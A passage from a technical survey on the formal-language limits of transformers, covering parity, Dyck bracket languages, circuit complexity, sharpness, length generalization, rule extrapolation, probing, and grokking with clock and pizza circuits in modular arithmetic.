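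The two-layer construction extends to unlimited depth under extra assumptions, such as giving the network the string's length. It avoids Hahn's limit by using layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each token's numbers to a common spread and can magnify a difference of 1/n to full size. Whether a transformer can represent Dyck-2 therefore depends on which parts of a real transformer the theorem includes.

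### Counting in cycles

Parity raises a different difficulty for hard attention. A head that searches for a 1 returns the same kind of answer whether the string contains two 1s or three. Another layer could look for the next 1, but a string can contain more 1s than the network has layers. Altabaa and colleagues summarize the theorems that make this limit precise. Hard-attention transformers that look only at earlier positions recognize exactly the star-free languages, which exclude parity. Those that look in both directions can recognize only languages in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows polynomially. Parity has been known to lie outside AC⁰ since the 1980s.

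The larger class TC⁰ adds threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value. Two layers of them can compute parity. Let s be the number of 1s, and let gate j output 1 if s ≥ j. Then

parity = gate 1 − gate 2 + gate 3 − gate 4 + …

With three 1s the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0. For a digit sum modulo 5, the repeating weights +1, +1, +1, +1, −4 give the remainder.

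This circuit needs more gates for longer strings, while a transformer keeps the same weights. Soft-attention transformers with about log n bits of precision can compute only problems in TC⁰, and perhaps not all of those, so the circuit doesn't prove that a transformer can do the same task. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer that computes parity, using layer normalization. They could not train a transformer to reach this solution, and a small change to one of its parameters sharply increased the loss.

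### Why training rarely finds parity

Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that this fragility is unavoidable. Their proof starts from average sensitivity, the average number of single-bit flips in an n-bit input that change the output (n for parity, about √n for majority).

Attention dilutes each bit to roughly 1/n of an average. For every single bit to decide the output, layer normalization has to magnify tiny differences, or the weights have to be very large, and the required magnification grows with the length. A slight change to the weights then upsets the magnified values. Hahn and Rofin measure this as sharpness, the average squared change in the output when the weights move a small distance in a random direction. For a sufficiently wide transformer with outputs of ±1, their theorem says roughly that

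sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity)/n

for long strings and arbitrarily small moves. For parity the right-hand side is 1. However small the change to the weights, there is a length beyond which it ruins the output. For majority the bound shrinks to zero.

Weights that compute parity are thus isolated points surrounded by weights that compute something much less sensitive, so gradient descent, which improves weights in small steps, has little information to lead it to them. The theorem also explains why a network that handles short strings can fail on longer ones, because an error in the weights that is harmless at 20 bits may produce wrong answers at 200.

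To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of length 4 to 30, with ten random starts per length. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For majority and two functions with even lower sensitivity, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly grew. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness rose abruptly exactly when the training loss fell to zero.

The difficulty disappears if the model is allowed to write down the running parity after each bit. Each new value depends only on the previous value and one more bit, so each step is sensitive to only a few inputs. With these intermediate steps, sharpness stayed low even at lengths around 300. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives the same explanation for why intermediate steps help with a task that some transformers can in principle do in one pass.

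The theorem covers only transformers that read the whole string in both directions, whereas language models use only the preceding text. It also describes the loss landscape for very long strings, not the course of training. Recurrent networks don't share transformers' difficulty with parity, because they can keep the running remainder in their state.

### Seven theories and three experiments

Altabaa and colleagues checked how well this body of theory predicts what transformers do. They took seven theories and worked out whether each one makes a task easy or hard, proving new results where the literature had gaps. Besides star-free languages, AC⁰, TC⁰ and sensitivity, they included three others:

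- C-RASP is a small programming language whose only way of moving information between positions is to count the earlier positions that meet a condition. Its programs compile directly into transformers.
- MPC (massively parallel computation) treats positions as machines with little memory that exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds.
- BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracles) cuts the string at an arbitrary point and asks whether a summary of fixed size and a fixed number of retrieved tokens are all that the second part needs from the first.

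Their predictions for parity and brackets are as follows:

| Theory | Parity | Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, bounded depth | Dyck-1, unbounded | Dyck-2, unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | hard | easy | hard | hard |
| AC⁰ | hard | easy | hard | hard |
| TC⁰ | easy | easy | easy | easy |
| C-RASP | hard | easy | easy | hard |
| MPC | easy | easy | easy | easy |
| BAPO | easy | easy | hard | hard |
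| Sensitivity | hard | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction |

C-RASP can express unbounded Dyck-1, which needs only a comparison of two counts, but not unbounded Dyck-2. If a string consists of opening brackets followed by an equal number of closing ones, it is valid in Dyck-2 only if the bracket types in the second half mirror those in the first. Checking this requires the type of every opening bracket, but a fixed set of counts carries only about log n bits for a string of length n.

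The full suite has seven families of tasks: Boolean functions such as majority and parity, looking up a position in a list, functions of a few hidden positions, binary addition, Dyck languages, chains of lookups, and questions about graphs. The Dyck task uses the strict test, in which a string counts as wrong if any of its predicted sets of legal next tokens is wrong. A string of 256 bracket pairs has 513 such sets, so a model that scores 90 percent makes only about one error per 4,900 sets, if errors are independent.

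In the first experiment, training and test strings had the same size n, which ranged from 8 to 256 (for brackets, n is the number of pairs). The network had four layers and used rotary position encoding, a common way to make attention depend on the distance between tokens. Each run used 256 to 65,536 training examples and 2,048 optimization steps, with five random seeds per setting.

In the second experiment, networks were trained on strings of size 8 to 32 and tested on strings up to size 256, using three network sizes, nine position encodings and five seeds. A single trained network had to pass at every string size tested.

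**Pretrained models.** The third gave five large language models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a description of the task and three solved examples. The models had reasoning switched off, and problem sizes ranged from 8 to 128.

A task counts as easy in an experiment if at least one network or model scores at least 90 percent at the largest size. For tasks with a single answer, the score is (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the model's accuracy and b is the accuracy of the best constant answer. For parity, b is one half, so a score of 90 percent requires 95 percent accuracy. Dyck scores are not adjusted. The main comparison used a depth limit of 4 for the bounded languages.

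| Experiment | Parity | Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, bounded depth | Dyck-1, unbounded | Dyck-2, unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | hard | easy | hard | hard |
| Longer strings | hard | hard | easy | hard |
| Pretrained, no reasoning | hard | hard | hard | hard |

Networks failed to learn parity even on the training data. With 8 bits and 65,536 training examples, accuracy on a sample of those examples was between 49.7 and 59.1 percent, although there are only 256 such strings and each appeared about 2,000 times during training. Altabaa and colleagues therefore suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the cause, and that star-free languages, AC⁰ and C-RASP gave the right prediction for the wrong reason. Networks did learn the parity of two or three hidden bits, where sensitivity stays constant. The training recipe must also have contributed to the failure on full parity, because Hahn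 and Rofin trained networks that fit parity at up to 30 bits, after discarding the runs that did not converge.

The two experiments on unbounded Dyck-1 gave different results because they tried different networks. The first tested networks at the length they trained on. It used only rotary encoding, and the networks succeeded only up to 64 pairs. The second tested networks at eight times their training length and searched 27 combinations of network size and encoding. The combination that passed, in one seed out of five, had no position encoding and an extra token at the start. This suits the C-RASP solution, which uses the number of preceding brackets but not their positions.

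The other networks' failures also make sense. In unbounded Dyck-1 an opening bracket is always legal, so a network only has to track whether the depth is zero. Averaged over 500 tokens, a depth of one differs from a depth of zero by 1/500. At 128 pairs and above, failing networks scored between 20 and 33 percent. A network that predicted as if the depth never returned to zero before the end would score about 25 percent.

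Bounded Dyck is easy according to all six theories that make a prediction, yet no network generalized to strings of 256 pairs. The choice of encodings may again be responsible. Yao and colleagues reported near-perfect accuracy on longer bounded strings with the single number i/n as the position encoding, whereas learned and sinusoidal encodings did not generalize well. The i/n encoding was not among the nine, and it would be hard to use in a model that writes from left to right, because the final length n is not known in advance.

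Across the whole suite, C-RASP's predictions were the most accurate, matching 16 of 19 outcomes at the same length, 13 of 16 on longer strings and 12 of 17 for pretrained models. These totals favor theories that predict difficulty, since predicting that every task is hard would match 11, 10 and 15. C-RASP also wrongly predicts that a basic task, looking up a position in a list, is hard, because it has no attention that depends on content. Small transformers learned that task at every size. Predictions of "hard" were generally more reliable than predictions of "easy", which rest either on hand-built weights that training may never reach or only on a failure to rule the task out.

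With reasoning off, the pretrained models handled only two kinds of task at size 128, checking whether all bits are 1 and checking whether a graph contains a given edge. They failed on majority, which small transformers learned easily, so the architecture alone does not explain their results. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 solved most of the suite at every size, including parity. Dyck was an exception, which Altabaa and colleagues attribute to the answer format. For 128 pairs, the model had to print 257 lists of legal tokens without a mistake. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better.

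### Knowing when a string may end

For the two-sided Dyck language, a relative of the Dyck languages, the obstacle is writing from left to right. In this language, a bracket and its partner cancel in either order, so `)(` is valid as well as `()`. A string is valid if repeatedly deleting adjacent partners leaves nothing. The string `([)]` is still invalid, because no two neighbours cancel.

Any string of these brackets can be completed by adding the partners of its symbols in reverse order, so, as with digit sums, only the end token can be illegal. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact in a proof. Suppose a left-to-right model can produce every valid string and no invalid one. The model can then reach any string of brackets, and it must give the end token a positive probability exactly when the string so far is valid. It therefore solves the recognition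 problem for the whole language.

For two or more bracket types, that problem is at least as hard as anything in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of simple gates can solve when their depth grows with log n. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If so, no such transformer can achieve both perfect validity and full coverage of this language at all lengths.

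Yang and colleagues contrast this with a masked diffusion model, which fills in placeholder tokens in any order, and they extend it with operations to insert, delete and re-mask tokens. Their construction for the two-sided language uses only inserting and filling. Each round inserts a placeholder at a random position, fills it with a random bracket, inserts a second placeholder directly after it, and fills that one with the partner. The two brackets cancel, so the string is valid after every round without a check of the whole string. Any valid string can be generated this way, because the rounds reverse the deletions that would reduce it to the empty string.

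The proof does not apply to matched parentheses in program code, although the paper presents the result as a lesson about them. Code uses ordinary brackets, and ordinary Dyck-k is in TC⁰. The proof also assumes a variant of softmax that can give tokens zero probability, and a model that writes only the string, with no intermediate working.

The extra operations helped with parity in an experiment. Yang and colleagues trained a network of about 200 parameters to read the first two bits, delete any 0s, delete both bits if they are 1s, and repeat. After training only on strings of length 2, the network was correct at every length they tested. Each step depends on only a couple of bits, as with the written-out running parity.

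## Where do trained models break the bracket rules?

A small network trained on bracket strings rarely breaks the rules on strings like those in its training set. Errors become common when brackets are nested more deeply than usual and, for some networks, when the string is simply longer.

### Five kinds of error

The stack procedure also shows how an invalid string fails. The table gives an example of each kind of error in Dyck-2. The depth limit of 2 applies only to the last row.

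| Error | Example | First bad position | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong closing type | `([)]` | 3, the `)` | The top of the stack is `[` |
| Closing with nothing open | `())(` | 3, the second `)` | The stack is empty |
| Ending too early | `([]` | 4, the end token | The stack still holds `(` |
| Never closing | `([][][]…` | none | The stack still holds `(` at the length cap |
| Exceeding the depth limit | `([()])` | 3, the second `(` | The stack would hold three brackets |

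A string that never closes has no first bad position, because every prefix of it is viable. A depth limit doesn't prevent this error, since the example never goes deeper than 2. When a program cuts a string off, the checker also can't determine whether the model would have gone on forever or needed only one more token.

Experiments differ in which of these errors they can detect. A test that gives the model a prefix and has it choose the next closing bracket detects only brackets of the wrong type. The strict test of legal next tokens also detects whether a model would allow a closing bracket when nothing is open.

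### Depth and length

Longer random strings also tend to be more deeply nested. In 2020, Bhattamishra and colleagues separated the effects of length and depth. They trained LSTMs and transformers on 10,000 strings of up to 50 brackets, once with no limit on depth and once with a limit of 10 for both training and test strings. The scores below are the percentage of test strings on which a network identified the legal next tokens at every step, averaged over the five best training configurations.

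| Language and network | Length 2–50, any depth | Length 52–100, any depth | Length 52–100, depth ≤ 10 | Length 102–150, depth ≤ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2, LSTM | 99.5 | 75.1 | 99.6 | 96.0 |
| Dyck-2, transformer | 95.1 | 21.8 | 92.1 | 36.3 |
| Dyck-4, LSTM | 97.8 | 50.7 | 95.1 | 87.0 |
| Dyck-4, transformer | 92.7 | 36.6 | 49.3 | 5.6 |

When nesting depth was limited, the LSTMs had almost no trouble with longer strings, so their trouble came mostly from depth. The transformers also had trouble with length, and Bhattamishra and colleagues suggested that this was because longer strings contain position encodings the network never trained on.

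The scores are low partly because the test is strict. If errors are independent, a score of 75.1 percent on strings of 76 brackets corresponds to about one wrong prediction in 265, and a score of 21.8 percent to about one in 50.

In another experiment, all strings had between 2 and 100 brackets. The networks were trained on strings nested up to 15 deep, then tested on five sets of increasingly deep strings. Their scores fell gradually, and the transformers did somewhat better than the LSTMs.

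Length is still a problem for small transformers. As the previous section described, Altabaa and colleagues found none that generalized to bounded strings of 256 pairs. However, *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) reports better length generalization on bounded Dyck languages when the network includes post-normalization, which rescales a layer's output. This fits the theory that normalization can restore a signal that attention has diluted over many tokens.

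Schulz and colleagues tested depth more directly. They trained a small transformer on a simple grammar of nested parentheses and gave it two kinds of prefix. One repeats a shallow unit, as in `(a)(a)(a)`, and the other only opens parentheses, as in `((((`. The correct next-token probabilities are the same after every prefix, so a perfect model would give identical predictions.

The error rose with the number of open brackets but stayed low as shallow prefixes grew longer. Adding other text before the deeply nested part made little difference, even when that text was ungrammatical. The difficulty therefore came from the unclosed brackets.

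A model can have this weakness and still reach a very low average loss, because deep prefixes are rare. The example Dyck-2 generator starts only about one string in 20,000 with ten opening brackets. Schulz and colleagues suspect that even a two-layer network could avoid the weakness with the right weights, at least up to a large depth, but that gradient descent doesn't find those weights.

They also tested GPT-5.1 Instant, a model from late 2025, on a few long arithmetic expressions. It solved all five shallow ones but only two of the five with a nesting depth of 7. The reasoning version, GPT-5.1 Thinking, solved them all. This was a very small test of an old model, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

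### How recursion multiplies errors

Schulz and colleagues also derived how recursion affects the total divergence. Let R be the number of times the start symbol S appears on the right-hand side of the rule that replaces it, and let E[R] be its average. Suppose the model makes the same error wherever S occurs. For a grammar whose only placeholder is S, their result then has the form

KL(p‖q) = C / (1 − E[R])

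where C is the divergence that one use of S contributes. In the probabilistic Dyck-2 grammar from the first section, the rules S → `(S)S` and S → `[S]S` each contain two new copies of S. If these two rules have a combined probability of 1/3, then E[R] = 2/3 and the total is 3C. At 7/16 it is 8C. The same local error therefore costs almost three times as much in the more recursive language. The real cost is probably higher, because the experiment with nested parentheses showed that the local error grows with depth.

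Schulz and colleagues tracked the divergence for each subgrammar (the part of the grammar that expands one placeholder) during training. Small transformers improved on all the subgrammars at the same time, unlike children, who master the simple parts first. The theorem that the total loss is a sum over subgrammars doesn't guarantee this, since training could reduce the terms one after another. Schulz and colleagues proved that learning is parallel by also assuming that a training step that helps one subgrammar never harms another.

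Training on a subgrammar before the full grammar lowered the final loss for some two-layer networks, but the benefit faded in larger ones.

### Grammars that are harder than brackets

A reader of a bracket string can pair each closing bracket with its partner immediately. Allen-Zhu and Li designed grammars that make such immediate decisions impossible. Their strings contain only the symbols 1, 2 and 3. In the hardest grammar, one placeholder can become 12 and another 121, so a reader who has just seen 12 doesn't know whether a unit has ended.

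Checking such a string generally requires dynamic programming. The checker first finds which placeholders could produce each short stretch of symbols. It then combines neighbouring stretches into longer ones, and accepts the string if the start symbol can produce all of it.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks of about 86 million parameters on 4.9 billion tokens. They had the networks generate strings from scratch and complete 50-symbol prefixes, with more than 20,000 samples for each case, and found that most outputs were valid. On one of the easier grammars, the standard GPT-2 design had a divergence of 0.00008 per symbol, and the median string had 278 symbols. If the logarithms are natural, the bound from the section on measurement suggests that at least about 98 percent of the model's strings should be valid.

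The output was also diverse. For the hardest grammar, the true distribution has an entropy of about 268 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated 270 bits for the output of a network with relative position information and 275 for that of the standard design. The standard design was much further from the true distribution, so its higher entropy doesn't indicate better learning. They also counted repeats among samples and showed that the networks could expand a single placeholder into at least 400 million different forms four levels down.

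### When the prompt already contains a mistake

Allen-Zhu and Li also gave their networks damaged prefixes, in which each symbol had a 15 percent chance of being replaced at random. They counted a completion as correct if it would have been valid after the original prefix. Networks trained on error-free strings succeeded about 30 percent of the time. Adding errors to the training data raised the success rate to between 60 and 82 percent, depending on the type of error.

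These higher scores required a low sampling temperature. At temperature 1, the networks trained on errors usually continued a correct prefix correctly but kept making mistakes after a damaged one.

After an error, no continuation can make the whole string valid, so it isn't obvious what a model should do next. One approach is to use a language that combines two rules. Strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, such as `aabb`, have equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. The prompt `abaa` has already broken the second rule, but a model can still satisfy the first by adding `bb`. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use the term rule extrapolation for cases where a model keeps following one rule after the prompt has broken the other.

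**The loss does not depend on how a model continues `abaa`.** The divergence KL(p‖q) averages over strings from the true distribution p, and none of these strings start with `abaa`. Suppose two models differ only after this prompt, where one writes `bb` and stops and the other writes only a's. Every string to which they assign different probabilities has p(x) = 0, so both models have the same divergence and expected loss.

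This remains true for softmax models, which give every prompt some probability. The earlier formula KL(p‖q) = KL(p‖q_L) − log V(q) shows why. The probability of writing `abaa` lowers the validity rate V(q), but the string is invalid whatever comes next, so the continuation changes neither term. Statisticians call the model's behaviour after such prompts non-identifiable, because even unlimited training data would not determine it.

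Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on aⁿbⁿ and tested them on invalid prompts of length 8. On average over 20 training runs, the models completed the prompts so that the full strings had equal numbers of a's and b's in 43.7 percent of cases. The researchers then added a training objective that rewarded either good or bad continuations of invalid prompts. These models had the same test loss as the original but very different rates of rule extrapolation. The 43.7 percent must therefore result from the architecture and the training procedure rather than from the loss alone.

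Prompts that are possible but very rare cause a similar problem, as in the earlier Dyck experiment with unusually many square brackets.

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to six languages and five architectures. The architectures included LSTMs and transformers, as well as Mamba, which replaces attention with a running state, and xLSTM, an LSTM with a larger, matrix-shaped memory. The table shows how often each network followed the rule that the prompt had not broken, as a percentage averaged over five runs. Chance is the score from picking every token at random.

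| Surviving rule | Rule broken by the prompt | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's | Starts with b | 50.0 | 86.2 | 67.9 | 59.1 | 44.5 |
| Even number of a's | b's before a's | 50.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.9 | 6.7 |
| As many a's as b's | a's before b's | 15.4 | 37.6 | 43.8 | 29.6 | 65.7 |
| Square brackets nest (Dyck-2) | Round brackets nest | 12.7 | 54.3 | 68.9 | 64.4 | 98.0 |
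| Equally many a's, b's and c's | a's, then b's, then c's | 0.3 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 9.9 | 18.7 |
| Square brackets pair (Shuffle-Dyck) | Round brackets pair | 12.7 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 68.4 | 98.0 |

The fifth architecture, a linear model, did not learn the languages even in distribution.

The transformers scored low in the first two rows because they had not learned the even-number rule, not because they failed to extrapolate it. Even after valid prompts, they followed it only 39.3 and 15.8 percent of the time. This matches the difficulty with parity in the previous section. In the other four languages, the transformers were best or close to it.

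The exact numbers deserve some caution. Mészáros and colleagues report the highest accuracies reached in training rather than those at a fixed point, which makes every network look better. They also evaluated only completions that ended, so the test can't detect a model that never closes its brackets. Accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation on aⁿbⁿ of 16 percentage points for the transformer and 21 for the LSTM.

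The bracket task may also be easier than it looks. Its invalid prompts begin with `)[`, and the text after that is correctly matched, so a network can succeed by closing the last open bracket, just as it would in a valid string. In aⁿbⁿ, by contrast, the prompt `abbb` requires two more a's, and no training string has an a after a b. This could explain why transformers scored 98.0 percent on Dyck-2 but only 65.7 percent on aⁿbⁿ.

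Mészáros and colleagues explain rule extrapolation by a preference for simplicity. They describe an ideal predictor that uses every program consistent with the training data and gives shorter ones more weight. After an invalid prompt, it would follow the simplest explanations of that data. No computer can run this predictor exactly, but the transformer showed a similar pattern during training. It first gave most of its probability to strings with the a's before the b's, and only later narrowed this to those that also had equal counts.

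This is consistent with the finding that transformers learn subgrammars in parallel, because a subgrammar generates one part of a string, while each rule here constrains the whole string.

### How the networks find the open bracket

A transformer might find the right closing bracket by attending to the last bracket still open, like a program reading the top of a stack. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that it can also succeed in very different ways.

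One method needs no selective attention. Suppose the first layer works out the depth of every bracket. In the second layer, let an opening bracket of type t at depth d contribute a vector v(t,d), and let its partner contribute −v(t,d). After the prefix `[()`, the sum is

v([,1) + v((,2) − v((,2) = v([,1)

The round brackets cancel, leaving only the open square bracket, and later computation can then identify its type. Uniform attention is enough because every token has the same weight in the sum. Wen and colleagues fixed the attention of some networks to be uniform, and those networks still learned the language with over 99 percent accuracy.

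In two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only bracket type and depth, the contributions of a matched pair must provably cancel for the network to predict perfectly at every length. Suppose a pair instead leaves a small remainder r, and let u be the contribution of the rest of the string. After β extra copies of the pair, the sum is u + βr. Normalization divides this sum by its own size, so for large β the result depends almost entirely on r, and the information in u about the open bracket disappears. A network can therefore do well on short strings and still fail on long ones with the same depth.

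Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks on Dyck-(2,4) strings shorter than 28 brackets. All the networks reached at least 97 percent accuracy at predicting a closing bracket, but few of their attention patterns resembled a stack. To compare 40 training runs, the researchers summed the squared differences between the runs' attention weights on the same 16-bracket prefix. The difference between two runs averaged 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without them, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

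Accuracy was much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. It improved when networks were penalized for changing their predictions after a block of matched brackets was added at the front. The penalty also brought matched pairs closer to cancelling. Schulz and colleagues, by contrast, found that matched brackets did little harm. Incomplete cancellation may become a serious problem only when a string is many times longer than those in training.

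### Information that is present and information that is used

Researchers often study a network's internal activity with a probe, a simple model trained to predict some quantity from that activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not be using it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested this distinction on brackets, where the correct quantities are known.

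One study trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on Dyck-(20,10) and on four harder languages with up to 40 bracket types and depths of up to 18. The basic networks chose the right type for 98.2 to 100 percent of closing brackets that were at least ten positions from their partners. Probes on a basic network recovered the type of the last open bracket perfectly, but only partly recovered the depth (correlation 0.67) and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure (0.35).

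The experimenters then interfered with the networks:

- **Removing the probe's directions.** They deleted the parts of the internal activity that the depth probe relied on, and accuracy in the harder languages did not fall. Deleting the two main directions for distance had no effect either, while deleting two random directions reduced accuracy by 19.7 percentage points on average.
- **Blocking attention.** In the harder languages, they stopped the second layer from attending to the last open bracket, and accuracy fell by 96.7 points. Blocking a random connection reduced it by only 1.4 points.
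- **Restoring activity.** They changed the type of an opening bracket so that the network made a mistake, then copied in activity from the correct run at the position of the closing bracket. Copying it before the second attention layer didn't help, but copying it afterwards always repaired the prediction.

The perfect repair in the last test was guaranteed because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, the remaining computation at that position must give the original answer once its input has been restored. The failure before the second attention layer is more informative because it shows that the bracket type had not yet reached this position.

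These results leave open whether the networks use depth and distance, because the probes read the output of the final block, after the second layer had already found the open bracket. When Sharma and colleagues instead removed the probe's directions while calculating the attention scores, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. They conclude that the network probably does use this information to decide where to attend.

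The networks trained by Sharma's group mostly had the stack-like attention that Wen and colleagues rarely saw. The second layer typically placed over 98 percent of its attention on the correct bracket. The difference may come from the languages. Adding up all the open brackets is manageable with two bracket types and a depth of 4, but a full stack in Dyck-(40,18) takes about 96 bits to describe, so looking up a single bracket may be easier. No experiment here tested this by varying only the language. Even among the group's own training runs, one reached similar accuracy with the lookup in the first layer instead of the second.

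The same caution applies to the harder grammars. Allen-Zhu and Li used the final layer of a trained network to predict which placeholders had produced each symbol. For the hardest grammar and a network with relative positions, accuracy was 92.9 to 100 percent, depending on the level of the grammar. For a network with random weights, it was 44.6 to 71.3 percent. They also found that symbols at the end of a unit tend to attend to the ends of nearby units, and argued that the networks carry out something like dynamic programming.

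This evidence shows that the necessary information is present and that attention could move it to the right places. But on this grammar, a version with fixed, uniform attention windows diverged only about a quarter as much as the standard design, though still more than twice as much as the network with relative positions. A model can therefore learn much of the grammar without attention that depends on the string's content.

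## Where do trained models break modular arithmetic?

Trained networks usually get the form of a modular equation right but its value wrong, so scoring arithmetic requires separate checks of the expression's form and the remainder.

### Well formed but false

A model that has learned the form of the equations but picks the remainder at random is right 1/p of the time, which is 20 percent for p = 5 and about 1 percent for p = 97. Accuracy clearly above 1/p is evidence that the model has learned something about the remainder. With half of the 9,409 addition equations modulo 97 held back for testing, a model that guesses gets about 48 of roughly 4,700 right, give or take 7, so even 2 percent accuracy would be hard to explain by luck.

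A network can get some test equations right without learning the whole rule. If it memorized the training half and learned only that a + b = b + a, it would get about half of the test equations right, because those equations appear in the training set with a and b swapped.

The 1/p baseline also assumes that all remainders are equally common. This is true for a + b modulo 97, but multiplication gives 0 more often than any other remainder. The product of two random digits from 0 to 4 is 0 modulo 5 with probability 1 − (4/5)², or 36 percent. Li and colleagues had transformers evaluate nested expressions modulo 5, and accuracy was 30.1 percent with each of five position encodings. A network that always answered 0 could probably score the same. The same transformers scored 20.0 percent when they had to find z in equations without multiplication, such as (1+z)+2 = 2.

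In *Variable Length Diffuse Everything*, Rojas, Ye and Tao (November 2026) scored whether equations were well formed separately from whether they were true, though they used ordinary decimal arithmetic rather than modular arithmetic. Their diffusion model starts from noise and refines it in many small steps, inserting new elements as it goes. They trained it on two million equations such as −(4.24 − 2.13)·4 = −8.56 + 0.12. They then generated 1,000 equations and counted each as valid if a grammar could parse it, and as balanced if its two sides differed by less than 0.5.

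| Model | Valid form (%) | Balanced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, 100,000 training steps | 91.9 | 20.5 |
| Same budget, symbols and numbers in one sequence | 92.9 | 24.9 |
| Larger model, 900,000 training steps | 94.3 | 49.3 |

The smaller model had already learned most of the form, so a larger network and longer training improved form little but more than doubled the share of balanced equations. The training equations have values between −10 and 10, and two random numbers from that range lie within 0.5 of each other about 5 percent of the time. That is the baseline here instead of 1/p, and the model's share of balanced equations is well above it. The tolerance would accept 2 + 2 = 4.4, however, so the share of exactly true equations must be lower.

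### Grokking

Networks trained on single equations modulo a prime can learn the rule long after they have memorized the training data. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 in *Grokking*, which named the effect. Their small networks fitted the training equations early, but accuracy on held-out equations stayed near chance for a long time before rising to nearly 100 percent.

The network changes more gradually than its test accuracy. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out what a one-layer transformer computes after grokking, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarizes their account of the training. The network first memorizes the equations. The parts of a general method then form gradually, but interference from the memorized answers hides their effect on test accuracy. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the general method because it is simpler. Test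 accuracy jumps when the memorized solution fades. The network can therefore still be learning the rule while its test accuracy is flat.

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) trained one-layer transformers to add between two and five numbers. The models learned all of these tasks, but grokking became less pronounced as the number of inputs grew.

### A clock inside the network

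The general method that Nanda and colleagues found treats addition as rotation, and later authors call it the clock:

1. Place each number a on a circle at the angle ka, where k is 2π/p times a whole number. The network stores the position as cos(ka) and sin(ka).
2. Add the angles of a and b with trigonometric identities such as cos(k(a+b)) = cos(ka)cos(kb) − sin(ka)sin(kb).
3. Score every possible answer c by cos(k(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder.

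Modulo 5, with k = 2π/5, each step is 72 degrees, so 4 lies at 288 degrees and 3 at 216. Adding these angles gives 504 degrees. Subtracting a full turn of 360 degrees, which corresponds to subtracting 5, leaves 144 degrees, the position of 2.

With only one value of k, small errors could change the answer when p is large. Modulo 97, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the networks in the original study used three to eight values of k, called frequencies. A wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores poorly at others, so adding the scores across frequencies separates it from the correct answer.

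Zhong and colleagues found another method in 2023, which they named the pizza. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out its steps. The network averages the two points on the circle, and the average points in the direction k(a+b)/2, or exactly opposite. The next layer doubles the angle, which gives k(a+b) in both cases. The score for an answer c is then

|cos(k(a−b)/2)| · cos(k(a+b−c))

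The first factor weakens the method when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre and its direction carries little information. The network then has to rely on other frequencies to determine the answer. Training settings influence which method a network learns, and one network can contain both the clock and the pizza.

Multiplication at first looked less orderly. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies equally. Networks also failed to grok multiplication when they had to use number representations taken from a network trained on addition or subtraction.

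Relabeling the numbers may explain this. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed number g, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 5 with g = 2, the numbers 4 and 3 are 2² and 2³. The exponents add to 5, which equals 1 modulo 4, and 2¹ = 2 is the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. A clock could use these exponents, called discrete logarithms. Number theory also shows that a cosine and sine pair over the exponents has the same combined strength at every nonzero frequency of the original numbers, so one simple clock would appear to use them all. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the clock analysis to multiplication and notes that Doshi and colleagues had already derived weights containing discrete logarithms for this task in 2024.

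### Longer expressions

The clock works on a finite table in which each number is a single token, so it offers little evidence about long inputs. Delétang and colleagues tested longer inputs using expressions modulo 5, with and without brackets. In these tests, a network typically trains on expressions of up to 40 symbols and then evaluates longer ones. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) still uses these tasks and tests 32 random inputs at every length from 41 to 500.

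*Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) compares architectures on modular arithmetic without brackets and on cycle navigation, a task with five positions on a circle. It reports three results per network, and the table shows their range when they differ.

| Network | Arithmetic without brackets (%) | Cycle navigation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 100 | 100 |
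| LSTM | 100 | 58–62 |
| Gated DeltaNet (linear recurrent) | 73–79 | 22–30 |
| Transformer, no position encoding | 76 | 20 |
| Transformer, rotary encoding | 25–36 | 22–24 |
| Log-depth recurrent unit | 100 | 100 |

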